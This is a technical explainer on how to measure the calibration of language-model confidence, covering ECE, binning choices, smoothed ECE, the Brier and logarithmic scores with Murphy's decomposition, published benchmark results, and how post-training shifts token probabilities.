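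| Model and questions | Accuracy, free | Accuracy, options | ECE, free | ECE, options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimpleQA | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 |
| GPT-4o, FaVIQ | 56.2% | 81.4% | 0.315 | 0.036 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 89.7% | 95.6% | 0.071 | 0.083 |

Chhikara concludes that showing a model alternative answers can greatly reduce miscalibration. The reduction seems to come mostly from the model getting more answers right. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 39 points and its calibration error fell by 43. If it was overconfident at every level, its mean confidence fell only from about 0.83 to about 0.79. With four options, even blind guessing is right a quarter of the time. The tester must also know the right answer to include it among the options, so the method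 can't provide a confidence in an answer to a new question.

Overconfidence explains at most about half of GPT-4o's 0.083 in the TriviaQA row, because a model that gets 95.6% right can't be overconfident by more than 4.4 points on average. The rest has to come from answers whose confidence was too low, so Chhikara's suggestion that the options inflated confidence on questions that were already easy can't be the full explanation. The prompt may explain the low confidence. The version for free answers included worked examples, and one of them gave "Paris" as the capital of France a confidence of only 91. A model that copies that scale will look underconfident on easy questions.

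The number of options also matters when the confidence comes from token probabilities. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested relational knowledge using 7,731 facts that each link two things, such as a person and a place of death. For each fact, they computed how likely the model was to write each candidate statement ("Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", "Balach Marri died in Iran") and divided that probability by the total for all the candidates. Calibration generally improved as they added candidates, and levelled off after 15 to 20.

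Dividing each option's probability by the total for the listed options can inflate confidence when the list is short, because it ignores the probability the model gives to other answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.04, the three wrong options 0.01 in total, and unlisted answers the other 0.95. After the division, the right answer has a confidence of 0.04/0.05, or 0.80.

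Kissling and colleagues also tried using the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely candidates as the confidence. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.25, the confidence is 0.35. There is no theoretical reason for this difference to equal the chance of being right, but it lowers confidences that are usually too high, and it cut the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.086 to 0.040.

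Averaging over five phrasings of each fact improved the Brier score further, from 0.130 to 0.076 for the same model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because when the phrasings led to different answers, the researchers kept the one with the lowest confidence. They therefore scored the average on a different and more doubtful set of answers, and doubtful answers that turn out wrong earn good Brier scores.

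### Which method works best

Recent comparisons have reached different results. Meyer and colleagues found stated confidence hard to outperform. Their results below include AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is no better than chance).

| Method | DeepSeek Flash, Brier | DeepSeek Flash, AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5, Brier | Claude Sonnet 5, AUROC |
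|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.042 | 0.956 | 0.049 | 0.937 |
| Stated in a second call | 0.132 | 0.920 | 0.061 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three samples | 0.057 | 0.765 | 0.148 | 0.790 |

Each model gave only eight or nine wrong answers, so small differences here mean nothing. Agreement was also at a disadvantage because three samples allow only four possible confidences, and the program compared answers using the same rule that had wrongly rejected "Hazell" as a match for "James Hazell" in grading.

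Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. Their test was far larger, with 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models to science and mathematics questions. The responses were long, averaging 2,403 tokens on the hardest set. Only agreement among ten samples was well calibrated. Stated confidences clustered on a few high values and, in instruction-tuned models, had no visible relation to accuracy. P(True) was often close to 1 whatever the answer, and multiplying confidences token by token gave nearly every response a confidence near zero.

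The models probably explain part of the difference, since those Müller and colleagues tested had at most 70 billion parameters and were weaker than Claude Sonnet 5. The questions may explain more of it. When a long calculation is too hard for a model, it tends to make different mistakes each time, so its wrong answers vary, whereas a model that has learned the wrong winner of a boxing match gives the same wrong answer every time. Answers are also easier to group when each one is a number or a listed option. Meyer and colleagues' result, though small, is more relevant to a test on short factual questions.

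A method can work on one set of factual questions and fail on another. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten scores on five small models. With Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, the probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.74, and P(True) had an AUROC of 0.63. On PopQA, which asks about less famous people and things, P(True) rose to 0.84 and token probability fell to 0.33, so wrong answers usually had higher token probabilities than correct ones.

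Srey and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, because all these scores measure the model's behaviour, which is only loosely related to truth. To correct this, they fit a curve from score to accuracy on questions with known answers. For the token probability on TriviaQA, this cut the calibration error from 0.64 to 0.06 and did not change the AUROC. A tester who does this is testing the model and the curve together, and has to fit the curve on questions separate from those in the test.

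**Claims in longer answers.** A biography can give the right birthplace but the wrong prize, so a single confidence for the whole text isn't very informative. Bouchard and colleagues split each response into claims, about 25 on average, and compared every claim with ten other responses to the same prompt. A smaller language model estimated the probability that each of those responses supported the claim, and the average became the claim's confidence. This takes about 250 comparisons per response, but they found almost no benefit from using more than five other responses.

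The best scores for claims had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and the topic. That is good enough for filtering. Dropping the half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims with the lowest scores raised the share that were right from 72% to about 90%. Calibration was weaker, with a calibration error rarely below 0.1. One likely reason is that a true claim gets a low score if the other biographies don't mention it. Meyer and colleagues tested stated confidence on 100 biographical claims from DeepSeek Flash. The mean was 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones, but there were only five contradicted claims.

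### Calibrated text and calibrated answers

All of this concerns the confidence attached to a given answer. The other sense of calibration is that a model writes something as often as its training text does. This comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model calibrated in that sense must make errors, even if its training data contain none. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where no pattern helps with a case the model hasn't seen. Let N be the number of training examples, and let s be the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%

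error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/364, it compares how often the model produces them with how often they occur in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. With 100 million examples, s = 0.20 and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18.

The share of facts seen once in training matters because it is a good estimate of how often the next question will be about a fact the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The model can't know a birthday it has never seen. If its training text gives a date where a birthday is asked for, a calibrated model gives a date too, and is wrong 364 times in 365. The theorem also counts "I don't know" as a valid answer, but a calibrated model gives that answer only about as often as its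 training text does.

A model can report its doubt without contradicting the theorem. Suppose it guesses 1,000 birthdays it has never seen and gets about 997 wrong. If it gives each guess a confidence of 1/365, or about 0.003, its confidences are perfectly calibrated and its expected Brier score is also about 0.003. Under the theorem, the 997 wrong guesses still count as errors, whatever confidence the model gave them.

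The doubt is also there to measure. Ask such a model for an unknown birthday 50 times, and the dates will scatter over the year. The most frequent will usually come up twice, for a confidence of 0.04, which is too high but still a clear warning. Einstein's birthday should come up nearly every time. (Kalai and colleagues propose bringing the doubt out in another way, by stating in the prompt what a wrong answer costs.)

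Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on SimpleQA, TriviaQA and two sets of mathematics problems, measuring confidence by the agreement among a model's answers. Nearly all the pretrained models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. The proposed explanation is that training would easily correct miscalibration. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time, shifting some probability to other answers would improve its predictions, which is what pretraining optimizes for.

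The explanation holds only if the model can predict how likely it is to reach each answer. The pretrained models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. Their most frequent answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more frequent than the others.

### What post-training does to token probabilities

Few people use a pretrained model directly. Developers train it further to follow instructions, write replies that people prefer, and solve problems with checkable answers. Much of this further training, called post-training, rewards good replies instead of accurate prediction.

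Pretraining and training on a reward affect calibration differently. Suppose that answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and that the model gives A with probability q and otherwise B. Pretraining minimises −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. A reward of 1 for each right answer averages 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. Training on the reward therefore pushes the model to answer A every time, and its token probabilities stop showing the 30% chance that A is wrong.

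Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the change on MMLU by comparing the pretrained and post-trained versions of six models, scoring the probabilities of all four options:

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8%, 69.1% | 0.066, 0.167 | 0.171, 0.201 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4%, 83.2% | 0.040, 0.137 | 0.114, 0.143 |
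| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5%, 58.1% | 0.062, 0.421 | 0.197, 0.416 |

All six became more accurate and worse calibrated. Their calibration error rose by 0.158 on average. The training itself accounted for 0.131 of that, and the chat format, which marks the turns of the user and the model, accounted for the rest.

The kind of post-training seems to matter. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The version trained only to imitate example replies stayed fairly well calibrated, which fits the explanation above, because imitation is still prediction. The version also trained on people's preferences was badly miscalibrated. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows Mistral and Llama models through the same stages and finds that training on preferences and on checkable answers multiplied confident errors by up to 13.7 on its measure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*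 (2026) blames the incentives, because developers train for what they measure and mostly don't measure calibration.

The damage doesn't occur in every model. Müller and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option, but that Mistral's mostly did not. Among models trained to reason before answering, gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one option early and also put nearly all the probability on it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options first, and were calibrated about as well as their pretrained versions, or better. The companies don't publish enough about their training to show why.

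Agreement among samples can also be an unreliable measure of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many of the post-trained models they tested were overconfident by this measure, whereas Müller and colleagues found it reliable in post-trained models. A tester can't assume that either result will hold for a new model.

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models with at most about 70 billion parameters, because the comparison requires both versions of a model. It also concerns token probabilities more than stated confidence. Claude Sonnet 5, which has been through post-training, stated confidences with a calibration error of only 0.048 on Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions.

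Before relying on token probabilities, a tester should check how they are distributed. If they are too high but still higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a curve fitted on labelled questions can correct them. If nearly every answer has a probability of 0.99, whether right or wrong, no curve can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and the tester needs another method.

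## Measuring calibration error

Once every answer has a confidence and a correctness label, the tester can measure how far the model is from perfect calibration, where accuracy at each confidence level equals that confidence. Most tests have too few answers at any one level to check this directly, so testers usually group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces this practice to tables that meteorologists drew up around 1920.

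### Ten answers worked by hand

Suppose a model gives ten answers at four levels of confidence, and each level is a bin:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Share of answers × size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.70 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.15 | 0.06 |

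A *reliability diagram* has one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Here the points for 0.20 and 0.60 are above the diagonal, where the model is underconfident, and the points for 0.70 and 0.90 are below it, where the model is overconfident.

The diagram should also show how many answers each bin holds, because a point based on two answers looks the same as one based on 200. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) add error bars that extend 1.96√(a(1 − a)/n) either side of a bin's accuracy a, where n is the number of answers in the bin. This formula is unreliable for very small bins. If a bin holds two answers and both are wrong, the error bar has zero length, as if the accuracy were known exactly. In one of their diagrams,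 Han and colleagues omit bins with fewer than 30 answers.

Three measures summarize the diagram. If bin b holds n_b of the n answers, with mean confidence c_b and accuracy a_b, then

calibration gap = Σ (n_b/n)(c_b − a_b)

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |c_b − a_b|

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n_b/n)(c_b − a_b)² ).

For the ten answers, the gap is −0.06 − 0.08 + 0.14 + 0.06 = +0.06, which is also the mean confidence of 0.66 minus the accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is the total of the last column, 0.34. The root mean square (RMS) error is √(0.018 + 0.032 + 0.098 + 0.009), or 0.40.

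Squaring gives large differences more weight. The bin at 0.70 accounts for 41% of the ECE but 62% of the sum under the square root. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) uses the squared version because extremely miscalibrated predictions tend to do more harm. With the same bins, the RMS error is always at least as large as the ECE, which is always at least as large as the size of the gap. An RMS error from one paper therefore can't be compared with an ECE from another.

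### How the bins change the result

Roelofs and colleagues describe 15 bins of equal width as the most popular choice, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten and warn that the result is sensitive to the number of bins. The result can also depend on which bin includes the answers that fall on a boundary. Suppose the tester sorts the ten answers into five bins of width 0.2, so that 0.60 is a boundary. If each bin includes its upper limit, the answers at 0.60 and 0.70 go into different bins and the ECE is 0.34, as before. If each bin includes its lower limit, they share a bin with a mean confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.50. Most of the overconfidence at 0.70 then cancels against the underconfidence at 0.60, and the ECE falls to 0.18. Language models often state round numbers, so a real test may have many answers on a boundary.

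Equal-width bins also work poorly for language models because stated confidences cluster near the top of the scale, so one or two bins hold nearly all the answers. Another method sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups of equal size. In simulations based on image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-size groups brought the measured calibration error closer to the true error.

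Tiny changes in confidence can greatly change the ECE, whatever the choice of bins. If a model gives five right answers a confidence of 0.501 and five wrong ones 0.499, and each confidence level has its own bin, the ECE is 0.499. Rounding all ten confidences to 0.50 reduces the ECE to zero.

### Smoothing instead of binning

Błasiok and Nakkiran replace the bins with a weighted average. To estimate accuracy at a given confidence, their method averages over all the answers, giving less weight to those with more distant confidences. The weights follow a bell curve whose width, σ, is called the bandwidth. With σ = 0.05, an answer at 0.60 has 0.135 times the weight of an answer at 0.70 in the estimate for 0.70. In the ten-answer example, this gives an estimated accuracy of about 12% at 0.70, whereas the binned diagram shows zero. Plotting the estimate at every confidence gives a smooth reliability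 diagram.

The matching error measure, smECE, smooths the differences between labels and confidences. If answer i has confidence c_i and label y_i, and K is the bell curve, with any part that would fall below 0 or above 1 folded back inside, then

smECE = ∫ | (1/n) Σ K(t, c_i)(y_i − c_i) | dt, for t from 0 to 1.

Errors in opposite directions cancel if they are close together, and a wider curve cancels more of them. For the ten answers, smECE is 0.27 at σ = 0.05. Błasiok and Nakkiran set the bandwidth σ equal to the smECE it produces, which makes both 0.18 here. By the same rule, the answers at 0.501 and 0.499 have an smECE of about 0.02, so rounding them to 0.50 hardly changes the result. A low smECE guarantees that small adjustments to the confidences would make them calibrated.

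Researchers still have to report the bandwidth. Nakkiran and colleagues fixed it at 0.05 to make their results comparable with those from bins of that width, although this gives a slightly weaker guarantee. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also lists an older measure called "smooth ECE", which smooths only the labels and uses a bandwidth of 0.01.

Smoothing may make little practical difference for some models. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, 2024) compared binned ECE with another smoothed version on image classifiers and found that the two closely tracked each other. But image classifiers produce a continuous range of probabilities, so the result may not hold for language models that state only a few round numbers.

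### Error that comes from small bins

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and a bin holds ten answers at 70% confidence. On average, the bin's accuracy will differ from 0.70 by 0.11, and the ECE counts that difference as error. With 100 answers in the bin, the average difference is 0.04. For a bin of n answers with confidence p, it is approximately

0.8 √(p(1 − p)/n).

The ECE uses only the size of each difference, not its direction, so averaging over more bins doesn't remove this error. A benchmark of 200 questions, such as ffrench-Constant and colleagues', has 20 answers per bin if the confidences are spread evenly over ten bins. A perfectly calibrated model would then have an ECE of about 0.07 on a single run. Roelofs and colleagues ran a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated classifier with 200 answers and 15 bins, and consistently measured a large error.

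A tester can use simulation to estimate how much of an ECE could be due to chance. The simulation gives each answer a random label, as if its confidence were exactly right, and then computes the ECE. For example, an answer with a confidence of 0.70 has a 70% chance of getting a label of 1. The tester repeats this a thousand times or more. In the ten-answer example, the simulated ECEs average 0.22, so chance could account for most of the measured 0.34. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.34 or higher about 6% of the time.

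The *debiased* estimator corrects the estimate by calculating how much error chance adds to each bin and subtracting it. Roelofs and colleagues' own correction, ECE-sweep, starts with two equal-sized bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They found the debiased estimator better for calibrated models and ECE-sweep better for miscalibrated ones. When they compared three ways of recalibrating each of ten image classifiers, ECE-sweep led to the same choice as their most careful estimate for seven classifiers, while the standard ECE did so for only three. However, ECE-sweep assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which isn't true of every language model.

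*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the problem by splitting the answers into two parts. The tester uses one part to judge whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level, and the other to measure the error in that direction. If the model is calibrated, those judgements are only guesses, and the measured errors average out to zero. On average, a wrong judgement can lower the estimate but not raise it, and the reduction is small where the model is nearly calibrated.

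### A perfect score from a constant confidence

If the model in the example gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.60, its accuracy would still be 0.60, so the gap, the ECE and the RMS error would all be zero. But the confidence scores would not help a user tell which four answers were wrong.

 

A much more useful model can have a worse ECE. If a model gave its six right answers a confidence of 0.80 and its four wrong answers 0.40, any threshold between those values would separate them perfectly, but the ECE would be 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.28.

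*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) points out that even with a smoothed measure, smECE, a model can appear well calibrated by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) adds a measure of sharpness to its calibration plots because two recalibration methods were hard to compare using smoothed diagrams alone. The Brier score's resolution term accounts for how well a model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

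### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark limited to questions that leading models got wrong, reports a calibration error next to each model's accuracy. Each model is prompted for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and o3-mini grades the answer. The benchmark uses root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, computed with code from *PixMix* (2021), a paper about training image classifiers. That code uses adaptive binning, which sets the bin limits according to the data.

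Most models tested in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* had calibration errors above 70%. Among models released before the benchmark, the errors ranged from 73% for DeepSeek R1 to 89% for GPT-4o.

Newer models do better. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, last updated in September 2026, the top model answers 54.8% of the questions correctly and has a calibration error of 39%. The second-place model gets 46.5% right and has the lowest calibration error on the list, 20%. Sonnet 5.5, in fourth place with 46.1%, has no calibration error listed. The other seven models in the top ten have errors between 38% and 57%.

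### Better confidence or only higher accuracy?

A model that states 95% confidence on every question has a calibration error of about 85% if it gets 10% of them right, and about 45% if it gets 50% right. The error falls by 40 points even though the model's confidence hasn't changed. The leaderboard doesn't show mean confidence, which readers need to tell whether a lower error comes from higher accuracy or lower confidence.

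Han and colleagues published it for four OpenAI models. In each case, accuracy plus calibration error came within three points of the mean confidence. For o1, for example, the sum is 8 + 83 = 91, and the mean confidence was 93%. (The error should never be smaller than the gap, so the two figures probably don't cover exactly the same answers.) The sum works as a rough estimate for other models as long as they are overconfident at nearly every level:

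| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Estimated mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |

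Higher accuracy explains most of the improvement. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, calibration error fell by 37 points while accuracy rose by 42, so the Gemini models' confidence seems to have risen slightly. Higher accuracy accounts for about 32 of the 37 points between the first and last Claude models in the table, and about 42 of the 51 points between the first and last GPT models, with lower confidence accounting for the rest.

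The second-place model on the leaderboard has almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its calibration error is 31 percentage points lower, so the difference must come from the confidences it states. This doesn't show that its confidences are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model with the same accuracy that stated 66% confidence for every answer would also have a calibration error of about 20%.

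Han and colleagues examined this question for o3, whose error of 34% was far below o1's 83%. o3's accuracy was only 12 points higher than o1's, at 20.3%, while its mean confidence was 55%, compared with 93% for o1. They replaced each model's confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100 and computed the error again. o3's error was then 36%, so its own confidences were not significantly better than random numbers. o1's error fell to 45%. A plot of o3's accuracy against its confidence showed no strong relation.

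On GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems, o3 got 96.7% right with a mean confidence of only 84% and a calibration error of 24%. Asking it to explain its confidence cut that error to 9%, mainly by eliminating confidences below 50%, and left accuracy almost unchanged. Its confidence was much lower on the hard exam than on these easy problems, but it was a better guide to which test the model was taking than to which of its exam answers were right.

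HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question subset, is now replacing the original exam. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* uses the subset in its current index and lists the full exam as a legacy evaluation. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 80.2% of HLE-Diamond correctly. At that accuracy, a model that reported 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of about 20%, as low as the best result on the original exam.

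## Computing a Brier score and splitting it into parts

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the tester groups the answers, and a model can bring it to zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. The Brier score needs no groups because it compares each answer's confidence with that answer's correctness label. It is also worse for a model with constant confidence than for an equally accurate and calibrated model whose confidences separate right answers from wrong ones.

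### The score for one answer

If an answer has confidence c and correctness label y, its Brier score is (c − y)². At 70% confidence, a right answer scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 and a wrong one scores 0.70² = 0.49. The score for a test of n answers is the average,

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (c_i − y_i)².

It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A model that gives every answer 50% scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy.

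Small changes in confidence have little effect on the Brier score. In the previous section, rounding confidences of 0.501 and 0.499 to 0.50 reduced the ECE from 0.499 to zero. The same rounding changes the Brier score only from 0.249 to 0.250.

### The score over all answer options

Brier wrote his formula for forecasts that give a probability to every possible outcome. For a multiple-choice question with r options, let f_j be the probability the model gives to option j, and let o_j be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The score for the question is

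Σ (f_j − o_j)², for j from 1 to r.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 to four options. If the option at 0.70 is right, the score is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.135. If the option at 0.20 is right, the score is 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 1.135. The worst possible score is 2, which a model gets when it puts all its probability on a wrong option.

With two options, Brier's formula gives double the one-answer score because it counts the same error once for each option. Brier's reported score of 0.19 for ten rain forecasts would be 0.095 on the one-answer scale from 0 to 1. With more options, there is no fixed conversion between the two scores. A model that guesses blindly among four options, at 25% each, scores 0.75 by Brier's formula and averages 0.1875 if the tester scores only the chosen answer. Some programs also divide by the number of options.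 Readers therefore need to know which formula a paper used before comparing its scores with others. The rest of this section uses the one-answer version, which suits questions with free-form answers because nobody can list all the options.

### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose that an answer has a probability p of being right and that the model reports a confidence c. The score is (1 − c)² with probability p and c² with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

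p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model's report affects only (c − p)², which is zero when c = p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest only when the model reports the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit a 1956 paper by John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea.

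If p is 0.70, honestly reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 95% raises it to 0.2725, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he tries to beat the system by using only zeros and ones.

Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that, under this formula, a confidence ten percentage points away from the true probability adds 0.01 to the Brier score on average, whether it is too high or too low and whatever the true probability is.

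Scores that look just as sensible can reward a model for misstating its confidence. Suppose the tester averages the absolute difference between confidence and label. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports confidence c, the expected score is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c. At p = 0.70, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.42, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. Lower is better, so the best strategy is to exaggerate.

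Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that once a model has written an answer, the answer is either right or wrong, so its objective probability of being right is 1 or 0. The remaining uncertainty comes from the model's limited information. In a test, the "true probability" p is best read as the share of right answers among all those the model cannot tell apart.

### What the score means for users

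A Brier score of 0.21 measures a loss, though its practical meaning isn't obvious. In an earlier example, an error was four times as bad as a lookup, so the user looked up every answer with a confidence below 0.75. Other users will have other thresholds. If an uncorrected error is a loss of 1, then for a user with threshold t, looking up an answer is a loss of 1 − t.

This user can waste effort in two ways. Accepting a wrong answer costs 1 when a lookup would have cost 1 − t, a waste of t. Looking up a right answer wastes 1 − t. Averaging over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives

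wrong answer: ∫ t dt, for t from 0 to c, = c²/2

right answer: ∫ (1 − t) dt, for t from c to 1, = (1 − c)²/2.

Both are half the Brier score, so the score is twice the average avoidable loss across users whose thresholds are spread evenly over the whole scale. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over thresholds in the same way to derive a reward for training models.

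The assumption that thresholds are spread evenly won't suit every application. Only 1% of these imaginary users have a threshold above 0.99, so a hospital that checks every answer unless it is at least 99% sure the answer is correct would learn little from the Brier score about how a model performs at that threshold.

### The logarithmic score

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It is also strictly proper, and lower is again better. It differs most from the Brier score on confident errors:

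| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | 9.21 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | infinite |

The Brier and logarithmic scores give different weights to users who act at different probability thresholds. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)). That weight grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1, so the logarithmic score depends much more on users who need near-certainty.

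Language models often state 100% confidence, and under the logarithmic score a single wrong answer at 100% makes the average for the whole test infinite. Testers can cap the confidences, but the choice of cap affects the result. In a test of 200 questions, one such error adds 0.023 to the average with a cap of 0.99 and 0.046 with a cap of 0.9999. Testers who use the logarithmic score should therefore publish the cap. For stated confidences, the Brier score is usually the easier choice.

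The two scores can also rank models differently. Hoessly discusses an event with a 10% chance of happening. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.10 and a forecast of 25% has one of 0.1125, so the forecast that rules the event out does better on the Brier score. The 25% forecast does better on the logarithmic score, where its expected score is 0.40 and the other forecast's is infinite. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score has to depend on how people will use the forecasts. Among forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

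### Splitting the score into three parts

A single Brier score doesn't show whether a model's confidences are too high or too low, or whether they fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into parts that distinguish these two problems. His derivation was long, but the algebra used above for a single answer gives the same result in a few lines.

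Group the answers by confidence. Group k contains a share w_k of all the answers, with confidence c_k and accuracy a_k, and the accuracy over the whole test is a. Within the group, a share a_k of the answers score (1 − c_k)² and the rest score c_k². The average is therefore

(c_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k).

This is the earlier formula with a_k in place of p. Averaging over all the groups gives

Brier score = Σ w_k(c_k − a_k)² + Σ w_k a_k(1 − a_k).

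The last sum can be divided further. The average of the group accuracies a_k is a, and the average of their squares is a² plus their variance, so

Σ w_k a_k(1 − a_k) = a(1 − a) − Σ w_k(a_k − a)².

Putting the two together,

Brier score = Σ w_k(c_k − a_k)² − Σ w_k(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

= calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration error here is the square of the RMS calibration error from the previous section. Meteorologists call this term "reliability", although a higher value means a less reliable forecast. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right.

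Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive way to see the parts. Replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its group improves the score by the calibration error. Then giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy, worsens the score by the resolution, and the resulting score is the uncertainty. The same method works with other scores, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score can be split this way.

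### Three models with 70 right answers

Suppose that three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. One gives every answer a confidence of 70%, and another gives every answer 95%. The third gives 90% to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are right. Its Brier score is

(54 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 16 × 0.36 + 24 × 0.16) / 100 = 0.15.

| Confidences | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
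|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 60, 40% on 40 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 95% on all | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2725 |

The uncertainty is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 for all three models because they have the same accuracy. The model with two levels of confidence is calibrated because it got 54 of 60 questions (90%) right at 90% confidence and 16 of 40 (40%) right at 40% confidence. Its resolution is 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.40 − 0.70)² = 0.06, which accounts for the entire difference between its Brier score and that of the model that always gives 70%.

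The model that always gives 95% has the worst score, but it is the easiest to improve. Lowering every confidence to 70% removes the calibration error and brings the score down to 0.21. Lowering the score further to 0.15 requires new information about which answers are right, which changing a constant confidence can't provide.

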